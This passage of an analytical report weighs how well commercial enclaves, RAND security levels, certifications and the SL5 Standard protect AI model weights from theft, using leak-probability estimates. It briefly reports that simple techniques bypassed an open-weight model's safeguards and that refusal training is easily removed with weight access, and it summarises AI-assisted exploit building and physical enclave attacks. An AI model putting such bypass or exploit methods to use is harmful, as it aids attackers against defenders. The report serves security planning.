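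The fourth step is the least certain. A stolen signing key is useful only until verifiers refuse it. If stolen weights lost their value just as quickly, losing them would be no worse than losing a key, and an enclave good enough for signing keys would be good enough for models. The argument therefore depends on the secrecy lifetime, which is how long the weights must stay secret before a leak no longer matters much.

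### How quickly rivals catch up

The main reason to expect a short secrecy lifetime is that AI models become outdated quickly. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months. Once an open-weight model can do everything a stolen one can, the thief has little that other people lack. This lag is therefore a rough measure of the secrecy lifetime.

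*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on November 4, 2026, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its launch day would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score.

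Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Two studies cover only skill at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry later published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with private ones.

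| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, five major releases | 64 to 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
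| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that public scores make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. Averages also hide large leads in particular skills. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. That skill could matter more to an attacker than the model's average score.

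Forecasting how far open-weight models will lag is difficult. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended one trend line, which had open-weight models catching up completely on December 3. On that day, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Dborin also found a steady lag of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. On cyberattack skills, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which then narrowed to 4 to 7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) says the gap "has broadly held" since July.

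All these measurements start when the public can first use the closed model, but the weights exist before then. In early September 2026, for example, Anthropic used an unreleased research model to find a flaw in server firmware, and the model was still internal when the company described the work on November 30. A thief who stole the weights in September would have had those three months in addition to the usual lag. A reasonable estimate of a leading model's secrecy lifetime is therefore two months to a year, and possibly longer for an unusual ability.

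This weakens the fourth step. Two months is only slightly longer than the 52 days that the median manufacturer took to offer a fix in SGX.Fail. If a verifier follows Intel's default and accepts unrepaired machines for 12 months, the repair could take longer than the stolen copy stays valuable. But a slow repair doesn't help the developer. The argument depends only on the copy staying valuable long enough to do serious harm, and on the repair not shortening that time.

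### Safeguards, short leads and computing power

A stolen model does not necessarily become obsolete when its developer releases a better one, because a criminal might well prefer an older model without restrictions to a newer one that has them. A thief escapes the developer's monitoring and bans, and AISI says that even refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is often easy to reverse with access to the weights.

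In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, tested how much such restrictions matter. They used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the difference is plausible because a company that runs a model itself can add checks outside the model.

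A model that can break into hospital networks stays dangerous for as long as the hospitals have the same flaws. But once anyone can download an equally capable model, the earlier theft gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The secrecy lifetime therefore ends when an unrestricted equivalent arrives, which may be long after the developer's next closed model comes out. If open-weight developers deliberately leave out some dangerous skill, a stolen model that has it could remain valuable for years. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so a lag of a few months in hacking is weak evidence about the lag in, for instance, help with biological weapons.

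Even a few months' head start can matter a great deal when defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The organisations found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, though not necessarily as well. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers could have searched the same software alongside the defenders. That would have cancelled most of the benefit of the restricted release, even though the head start would have lasted only about five months anyway.

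Another objection is that weights are useless without computing power. About 25 H100s can hold a large model, but serving millions of customers takes far more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A shortage of chips could therefore keep a foreign rival from offering a stolen model widely or training a much larger successor.

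A thief's limited computing capacity would help protect the developer's revenue, but it would do much less to prevent a few targeted attacks for espionage or sabotage. On one of AISI's simulated corporate networks, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices. The models did not always finish the attack, but a thief could afford to try many times. An intelligence service would also need far less than ten per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to run one stolen model.

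### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often attackers obtain weights from a real enclave deployment. Suppose that such breaks happen at an average rate of λ per year, that the rate stays constant, and that one break does not affect the chance of another. The probability of at least one leak in T years is then

P(leak) = 1 − exp(−λT).

With λ = 0.1, or one break every ten years on average, the chance of a leak within two years is 18%. To keep that chance to 1%, the developer would need an enclave 20 times as reliable, with λ of about 0.005, or one break every 200 years. No commercial vendor offers evidence of such reliability.

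The rate λ depends on how often usable flaws appear and how likely each is to lead to theft of the weights before the developer closes it off. If a platform has two usable flaws a year, and each has a 5% chance of leading to theft, λ is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Faster repair can reduce the 5%, so the fifth step of the argument would go too far if it implied that developers should ignore recovery, which is valuable to the extent that it prevents the first theft.

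A simple probability treats a leak on the last day as being as bad as one on the first. To allow for ageing, suppose that the value of the weights falls at a constant rate r, so that a fraction exp(−rt) remains after t years, and that a leak destroys whatever value remains. The expected loss, as a share of the initial value, is

λ/(λ + r) × (1 − exp(−(λ + r)T)).

If the value halves every year, r is about 0.69. With λ = 0.1 and T = 2, the expected loss is then about 10%.

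By contrast, a vendor can replace a stolen signing key, and we assume this happens 52 days after the theft. If the key's value is its remaining usefulness, which also halves every year, the thief gets only the part that falls within those 52 days, about 9%, and the owner keeps the rest. With the same break rate, the owner's expected loss over two years is about 1%. The true loss may be slightly higher, because the 52 days are counted from public disclosure and the theft may have happened earlier.

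| Time for the value to halve | Expected loss on the weights | Expected loss on the signing key | Break rate that would cut the weights' loss to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 1.0% | Once in about 110 years |
| Four months | 4.5% | 1.2% | Once in about 47 years |
| Two months | 2.3% | 1.1% | Once in about 24 years |

If the value of the weights halves every year, they need an enclave that breaks about a tenth as often as the one in the example to be as safe as the key. If it halves every two months, the enclave can break about 40% as often. A developer whose models lose value very quickly therefore has a fair case for accepting a weaker enclave.

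If the vendor replaces the key in 26 days instead of 52, the expected loss on a key whose value halves every year drops from 1.0% to about 0.5%. The expected loss on the weights stays at 10% unless the faster repair also prevents some thefts.

There are two reasons to be careful with the lower figures in the table. The first is that they follow a single model as it ages, while a developer keeps producing new ones. If the developer puts a new flagship model into the same enclaves every four months, there is always a recent model to steal, and the chance that some recent model leaks within two years is still 18%, however quickly each one ages.

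The other is that an expected loss averages very different outcomes. In the example, the developer has an 82% chance of losing nothing and an 18% chance of losing whatever the model is worth on the day of the leak. If the loss is only money, a company can treat the average as a cost of doing business. The average is a poor guide if leaked weights could help somebody cause a disaster, because the people harmed cannot spread that loss over many models. For a model that dangerous, it makes more sense to set a limit on the probability of a leak during the secrecy lifetime.

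### Ten sites instead of one

A developer that delivers the model to ten customers gives attackers ten places to look for a copy. If the sites have unrelated flaws and each breaks at a rate of 0.1 a year, the combined rate is 1 a year, and the chance of at least one leak in two years is 86%. To keep that chance at 1%, each site could break only about once in 2,000 years on average.

If the only flaw is one that all ten sites share because they use the same processor and software, the chance of a leak stays at 18%, but a leak exposes all ten sites at once. For ten copies of the same model, a shared flaw is much better than independent flaws, since the first stolen copy gives the thief everything. For ten different models, or for the customers' own data, losing all ten would be far worse than losing one.

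A developer that puts its weights in three kinds of enclave is less safe than one that uses a single kind, because only one of the three has to fail for the weights to leak. The usual advice to avoid depending on one supplier works for backups, since a bank that uses three kinds of storage loses its data only if all three fail. Variety would protect weights in the same way if an attacker had to break all three enclaves to get the model.

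Real sites have both kinds of flaw. Suppose a shared flaw leads to a leak at a rate of 0.08 per year, and local problems such as a careless administrator add 0.02 at each site. The combined rate for ten sites is 0.08 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.28 per year, which gives a 43% chance of a leak in two years, compared with 18% for one site. In this example the local problems, which are minor at any single site, account for most of the risk at ten.

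### Two years against a determined state

In an online forum discussion of how well AI companies could protect their weights, one participant described the goal as an 80–90% chance of withstanding a top-priority effort by the Chinese state for two years. The participant thought SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, would provide roughly this much protection. In the model above, that range corresponds to a break rate λ of about 0.05 to 0.11. The rate of 0.1 that produced an 18% chance of a leak is therefore near the weaker end of what this participant expected from SL5.

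These figures assume that the state attempts an operation, which RAND describes as involving about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance of such an attempt in the next two years and an 80–90% chance of withstanding it, the overall risk of a leak from that source is about 3–7%. A developer of the world's leading model might think an attempt is much more likely.

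Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could achieve even 80% for two years against such an attacker while the file was in use. They thought no measures, including RAND's, would be enough short of not creating the model. They also expected companies to reject the requirements for isolation and supplier control, and to adopt something weaker under the same name. Neither person offered data for the percentages. The prediction about companies seems better supported than the claim about 80%, since RAND's scale is from 2024 and outside reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3.

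If the sceptic is right, no enclave will bring λ anywhere near 0.005 against such an attacker. The developer could still lower λ by reducing the number of attempts, because λ depends on how often somebody tries as well as how often they succeed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, and protecting weights and other components with enclaves came fourth. The ranking records opinions, and several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, although the top-ranked item, deterrence, is a job for governments.

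### Flaws that nobody has reported

Counting published attacks can give an estimate of λ that is too high or too low. Many published attacks need physical access or unusual privileges, so they would fail at a well-guarded site. But the count omits flaws that attackers find and keep secret, which the vendor has no reason to begin repairing.

A security flaw can go undiscovered for many years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a mistake dating from April 2008 in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers base their servers' start-up firmware. An attacker who can reach a server over the network during start-up can use the flaw to run their own code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers used it to start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was switched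 on.

Google's team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic's team found it independently in early September, using a model that worked from the code alone. The flaw became public on October 22. No one is known to have reported it for 18 years, and then two groups found it within about four months of each other. An attacker with comparable tools could have found it that same summer, and most server owners would not have known about it until at least October.

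Two discoveries of one flaw are not enough to estimate how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Both teams were also looking at an obvious target. The affected part of EDK II had no designated maintainer from mid-2023, and researchers had already published nine flaws in it in January 2024. Overlap may be much rarer in a processor's private code, which outsiders cannot easily read.

This firmware flaw would not open an enclave by itself, because SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the start-up firmware may be hostile. But Mior depends on a modified BIOS, so controlling the firmware can still help an attacker. A developer that counts only flaws in the enclave itself will miss such combinations.

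### How AI changes the break rate

AI tools that find flaws can reduce λ if defenders use them first. OpenAI said its cybersecurity model found and patched nearly 1,000 security problems in the Linux kernel (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). This matters for enclaves because many protected virtual machines run Linux, which makes its kernel part of the TCB. Researchers are also applying language models directly to enclaves, as in *Finding Missing Input Validation in TEEs via LLM-Assisted Symbolic Execution* (2026), which concerns missing checks on incoming data.

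AI can also help write the fix. For the EDK II flaw, Anthropic's model produced a fix, versions of it for older releases, tests, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked these before sending the fix to the project.

However, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach the machines that need it. AMD's schedule for the November attacks has a similar gap. AMD dated its own fixes August 12, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The version most customers would install was not yet available when the public learned of Mior.

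Attackers can use AI to take advantage of this delay. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model used what each fix changed to work out the flaw and build an attack. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's weights are available to anyone, so an attacker doesn't need an AI company's permission to do the same.

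Browser makers deliver updates much faster than server makers deliver firmware, so enclaves may be more exposed to this method. Many enclave components are harder targets, though, because their vendors distribute updates without readable source code. Nobody has shown the same cheap, automatic process working on processor microcode. The TDX module and EDK II are easier to study because their source code is public. Intel's 12-month default looks particularly risky because it gives an attacker up to a year to turn a published fix into an exploit for machines that verifiers still accept.

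Attackers' tools are improving quickly. According to The Decoder, the research group Lyptus Research measured how long a human would take to do the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, and found that this time has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. This is a good reason to doubt that λ will stay constant for two years. It does not mean that enclaves will break twice as often every six months, because longer tasks are only one part of an attack and defenders have the same tools.

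If the rate changes, the developer has to add it up over the whole period:

P(leak) = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt), from 0 to T.

Suppose again that λ starts at 0.1. If it stays constant, the chance of a leak within two years is 18%. If it doubles every year, the chance is 35%. If it halves every year, because defenders are fixing old flaws faster than attackers can use them, the chance is 10%.

Over the next year or two, the break rate for enclaves on customers' premises seems more likely to rise than fall. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and the writing of fixes, but the slowest parts of a repair are still distribution, installation and the verifier's decision to refuse old versions. No update will stop an interposer from reading the memory bus on today's servers. The break rate could fall later if AI finds most of the old flaws and helps vendors avoid new ones, but a developer releasing weights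 now cannot wait for that. If the developer wants no more than a 1% chance of a leak in two years and expects the break rate to double annually, it needs an enclave with an initial break rate of no more than about once in 430 years.

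## Which security levels meet the demand

A developer has to rely on rough evidence of how often an enclave will be broken, because no vendor sells one rated at one break in 430 years and no laboratory could measure a rate that low. RAND's security levels describe which attackers a whole organisation should be able to withstand, and certificates such as FIPS 140-3 show that a laboratory has tested a specific piece of hardware.

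### RAND's five attackers and five levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people who protect frontier AI companies. It sorted attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes by the resources behind them and defined a security level to match each.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
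| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
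| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations | SL5 |

An OC1 attacker could afford the equipment for TEE.fail, although few amateurs would have the skill to carry out the attack. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. The bank's administrator is similar to these insiders, since he or she already has access to the server.

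RAND words its definitions more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation.

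To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights. It asked experts how likely a single operation of each class was to make progress with each method against an ordinary technology company. The lowest score, 1, means a chance of up to 20%. RAND generally adds a protection at the first level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. This rule is coarse for a developer that wants no more than a 1% chance of a leak in two years, because an attack that works one time in six could count as infeasible. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same company.

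### What RAND says about enclaves

SL3 does not require enclaves. It requires developers to limit the number of copies of the weights, keep them on dedicated machines, and have staff use them through software that makes them hard to copy. It also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A developer could argue that a bank running the model in an enclave has no access to the weights, but that is true only if the enclave keeps the bank from extracting them.

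SL4 calls for confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in enclaves, "when available". RAND attaches conditions:

- The enclave must protect against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and exist nowhere else.
- The enclave must run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

The bank deployment fails the first two conditions. The second is fairly easy to fix. The developer's key service currently holds a copy of the data key, but after delivery the enclave could re-encrypt the weights under its own key, and the developer could then delete the delivery key. The first condition is harder to meet because Intel and AMD exclude attacks such as TEE.fail from the threats their enclaves are meant to protect against.

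SL4 also bans third parties from the "protected setup" around the weights, which at the bank would be the bank's own server room. Taken literally, the ban rules out the deployment however good the enclave is. RAND is not quite consistent, because at SL5 it expects copies on customers' premises to run in specialised hardware.

An enclave is also only one of several protections RAND recommends. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. At the bank, the same few people may control the door, the network and the server, so protections that look independent could fail together.

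For SL5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. The organisations that issue the internet's security certificates keep their most important keys in HSMs. RAND's device would hold the entire model, not just the decryption key, and would allow only inference (running the model to get answers) and restricted fine-tuning. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and said nobody could yet achieve SL5.

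The experts nevertheless agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. RAND called it feasible in the near term but not ready for production as of mid-2024.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

In certification, assurance means the grounds for believing that a product does what its maker claims. A maker can have excellent evidence for a modest claim, so a buyer has to read both the claim and the evidence.

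FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test a module against the requirements for one of four security levels, and the physical requirements matter most here.

| Level | Main physical requirement for hardware | What it could do for a stolen-weights problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Very little against someone with access |
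| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Reveal an attack afterwards |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover | Stop some attacks before the secret gets out |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to penetrate the enclosure from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Stop more of them |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "tamper evidence" for the Level 2 approach and "tamper responsiveness" for the automatic erasure of secrets. An owner who finds a broken seal can still revoke a signing key but can't revoke leaked weights, so weights need hardware that reacts during the attack.

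A FIPS certificate covers the module that handles the keys, but usually not the processors that run the model. Even a Level 3 HSM would release a developer's data key if the key service accepted a forged attestation. The testing laboratory also checks the module against a fixed list of requirements and does not test whether a team with a given budget could break in.

RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has no level above 4. RAND adds that conforming to the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

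### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort. The maker first writes a security target, which sets out what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. Evaluators then examine the product's design, development and testing, and the assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly they do so. A separate grade, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, describes how strong an attacker the product must resist.

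For this grade, evaluators look for attacks and give each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. In the general version of the scheme, TEE.fail might score as follows. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an evaluation.

| Factor | At the bank, by an administrator | In a guarded data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to a month | 4 | 4 |
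| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: published information | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the server | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 (moderate) | 24 (high) |

A product can earn AVA_VAN.5, the top grade, only if it has no exploitable weakness that scores below 25. TEE.fail would therefore keep a server from earning it with or without guards, though guards make the attack much harder.

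The scale is less useful against a state. Its highest time category is "more than six months" and its highest expertise category is "multiple experts", so it hardly distinguishes a good university laboratory from an OC5 operation with 1,000 people. Evaluators also count only attacks that the security target covers. If the target assumes that guards keep strangers away from the server, an interposer does not count against the product, so an enclave with a respectable certificate could still lose its keys to TEE.fail.

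Both schemes certify a particular version of a product. After an update, the maker must have the change assessed, and the customer may have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. This suits simple devices that rarely change, but it is awkward for enclaves, which Intel repairs about twice a year.

Testing by hired attackers, known as red-teaming, can fill some of the gaps. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. To compensate, they suggest giving the testers insider credentials, physical access and full knowledge of the system. Even then, a failed attempt by a small team is weak evidence about what a state could do over several years.

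### The SL5 Standard

RAND described SL5 in outline. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn that outline into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. The first draft, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026. Its several dozen controls supplement those in NIST's general catalogue. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 companies could be ready to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

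The standard puts the weights in what it calls Weight Enclaves. These are isolated networks of machines, each inside a single building, and not enclaves in a processor. They sit within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The main rules for them include:

- Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works in the area, and everyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort.
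- Shielded racks keep electromagnetic signals from revealing what the machines are doing.
- The connection out of the network is physically too slow to carry the weights in any useful time.

Traffic between buildings on the larger network passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers and each certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. Using different suppliers helps because an attacker has to break each device separately.

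The design still includes processor-level protection, but Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI accelerators fall short. An SL5 accelerator would control its own memory, so that even an attacker who had taken over its host server could not read the weights through that server. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on an enclave in the main processor, and TEE.fail exploited this kind of dependence. Threat models for commercial accelerators also exclude physical attacks, whereas the standard calls for tamper protection wherever the weights exist in readable form, including the computing cores.

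Another gap is that a compromised server could make an accelerator perform a series of approved operations that together copy the weights out, even though no single one does. Current accelerators cannot prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. Developers could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing. This would not require the chip maker's help but could make the software more complicated.

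The standard barely covers serving customers. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from using the model internally than from selling access. The bank could not send a question to a model on a network with no outside connections, let alone run a copy.

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the most capable states. They are also unsure how much assurance a facility provides when the company's own security chief certifies it. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the default path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5.

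### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, develops RAND's idea of an HSM for models. The experts they consulted ranked a secure weight module eighth in importance, four places below ordinary confidential computing.

The module would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculation inside. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and its processor would have no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to write a program that copies the weights. A user could do little more than submit a request and receive an answer. The weights would be loaded once into a memory area, and fixed pathways would let the chip calculate with them but keep them out of the area that holds inputs and answers. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

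This design would shrink the trusted computing base, which has dozens of components in a commercial enclave. A simple device has fewer places for flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections hold. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a mistake in fixed circuits may be permanent, whereas a vendor can work around many flaws in a commercial processor with new microcode. The module would therefore depend more on a correct design and less on later repair, which seems a good trade for secrets that cannot be replaced. It would still have some firmware, and Gekker and colleagues want a way to update it without breaking attestation or creating an opportunity for attack.

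The module is much harder to build than an HSM because it has to enclose something close to a full GPU, whereas HSMs contain fairly simple chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast connections to one another, and each pipe or cable has to pass through the tamper-resistant enclosure. A model that fills 25 H100s would need a group of modules with encrypted links between them. The same paper found little evidence in 2024 that tamper-proofing works in practice.

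Existing standards do not establish how strong the enclosure must be. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3 was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. They want a new specification that also covers sophisticated physical attacks and attempts to read secrets from the device's power use or electromagnetic signals. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Had work started when the paper came out, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030, possibly after the SL5 Task Force's target. The complete module, with its special accelerator and narrow interface, is probably several years from production.

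Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because users still see the model's answers. Somebody also has to hold the keys used to authorize modules to receive weights, and stealing those keys could be easier than breaking into a module.

### What developers and the EU require

Developers' safety frameworks tie security to what a model can do. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework referred to RAND's levels and recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, covered attacks by criminal groups and ordinary insiders but expressly excluded attacks by the most capable states.

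The frameworks are less definite about enclaves. Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models, and that frontier safety policies call for stronger controls, "possibly including" confidential computing, from ASL-4 upwards. OpenAI has called for extending confidential computing to AI accelerators. None of this requires an enclave to survive an interposer, and companies can rewrite their own frameworks. The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 also suggest that the companies' current security falls short of their goals.

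The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures for unreleased weights, such as a register of every device that holds them, encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing with attested hardware "as appropriate". It does not require a particular RAND level or certificate, so the security a company needs under the code depends largely on which attackers it names.

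The code exempts a model from these security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one. This is close to the idea of a secrecy lifetime, but a comparison of general capability could exempt a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

### Are commercial enclaves enough?

People who work on weight security give different answers, partly because they have different models and attackers in mind.

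There is a good case for using commercial enclaves against remote attackers, because taking over an administrator's account is no longer enough to read the weights. Gekker and colleagues add that attestation lets a company prove its security to customers, which could encourage competitors to follow. Enclaves also let developers sell models to customers who must keep their data on their own machines. But a developer might treat the enclave as permission to send weights to places it would never have sent them before, which could increase the chance of a leak even though the weights are better protected.

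Under a stricter view, enclaves are acceptable only inside guarded facilities. This is close to the chip makers' position and to RAND's SL4, although RAND also wants the enclave itself to resist physical attack. Guards make sense for what *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls a covertly adversarial setting, in which attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught. Cameras, inspections and seals can deter these attackers, but they do much less in an openly adversarial setting, such as a government seizing a data centre. Guards and staff can also be bribed. RAND's experts gave an OC3 attacker a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery at a company with basic security, and an OC5 attacker more than 80%.

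Commercial enclaves are weak against physical attack, which is why some people think the most valuable weights need purpose-built hardware. But nobody can buy a secure weight module today, so a developer that takes this view and has to decide this year would have to keep the weights at home.

The most restrictive answer is that such weights should never leave the developer's control. Customers would send their questions over a network, and outside researchers or government testers who need closer access would come to the developer's facility. RAND's ban on third-party access and the SL5 Standard's isolated network both support this answer. But the bank would have to let its data leave the building, and a foreign government may refuse to depend on a service that another country's company can switch off.

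These answers are compatible when each is limited to a particular model and attacker. The matches below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not ratings from RAND or any other body.

| Model | Attacker the developer wants to stop | Reasonable arrangement now |
|---|---|---|
| Little better than what anyone can download | Criminals and curious staff | A commercial enclave on the customer's premises, with prompt updates |
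| A leading commercial model | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A commercial enclave in a guarded facility that the customer does not control |
| A leading model of interest to foreign governments | Ordinary state operations (OC4) | The developer's own isolated facility, with enclaves as one layer among several |
| A model that could automate AI research or help cause a disaster | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | No outside copies, and as much of the SL5 Standard as the developer can put in place |

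The bank could therefore run an older model on its own servers and use the newest one over a network. If a good secure weight module becomes available, the developer could reconsider the third row first, then reconsider the last row only after the module has survived years of serious attack.

The developer's own copy of the weights may be the easiest to steal, so keeping weights in-house does not make them safe. Suppose that copy leaks at a rate of 0.1 per year and a well-guarded customer site adds 0.02. The chance of a leak within two years is about 21%. Closing the customer site reduces it to 18%, while halving the developer's own leak rate and keeping the site open reduces it to 13%. A developer at SL3 may gain more from improving its own security than from demanding a better enclave at the bank.

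Weights and the techniques used to develop them also don't always need the same protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reuse RAND's five attacker classes but set separate levels for the techniques that improve models. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. But the techniques are in researchers' heads, messages and code, so no enclave can contain them, and a rival who learns them may be able to train a similar model without stealing anything from a processor.

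## Ways to limit a loss that cannot be undone

Nobody can recall leaked weights, so a developer can limit the loss only before the thief has a usable copy. Some measures slow the theft, while others reduce how much a single breach exposes.

### Limits on outgoing data

If a developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, an intruder who has taken over its servers needs about 11.6 days to send out a one-terabyte model, and somebody may notice and cut the connection before then.

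The cap on outgoing data has to be in separate hardware, because an intruder could switch off a limit that runs on the servers. A cable, for example, can't carry more than its capacity, even if the intruder controls every program on the servers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, compares this to building a robot too weak to injure anyone.

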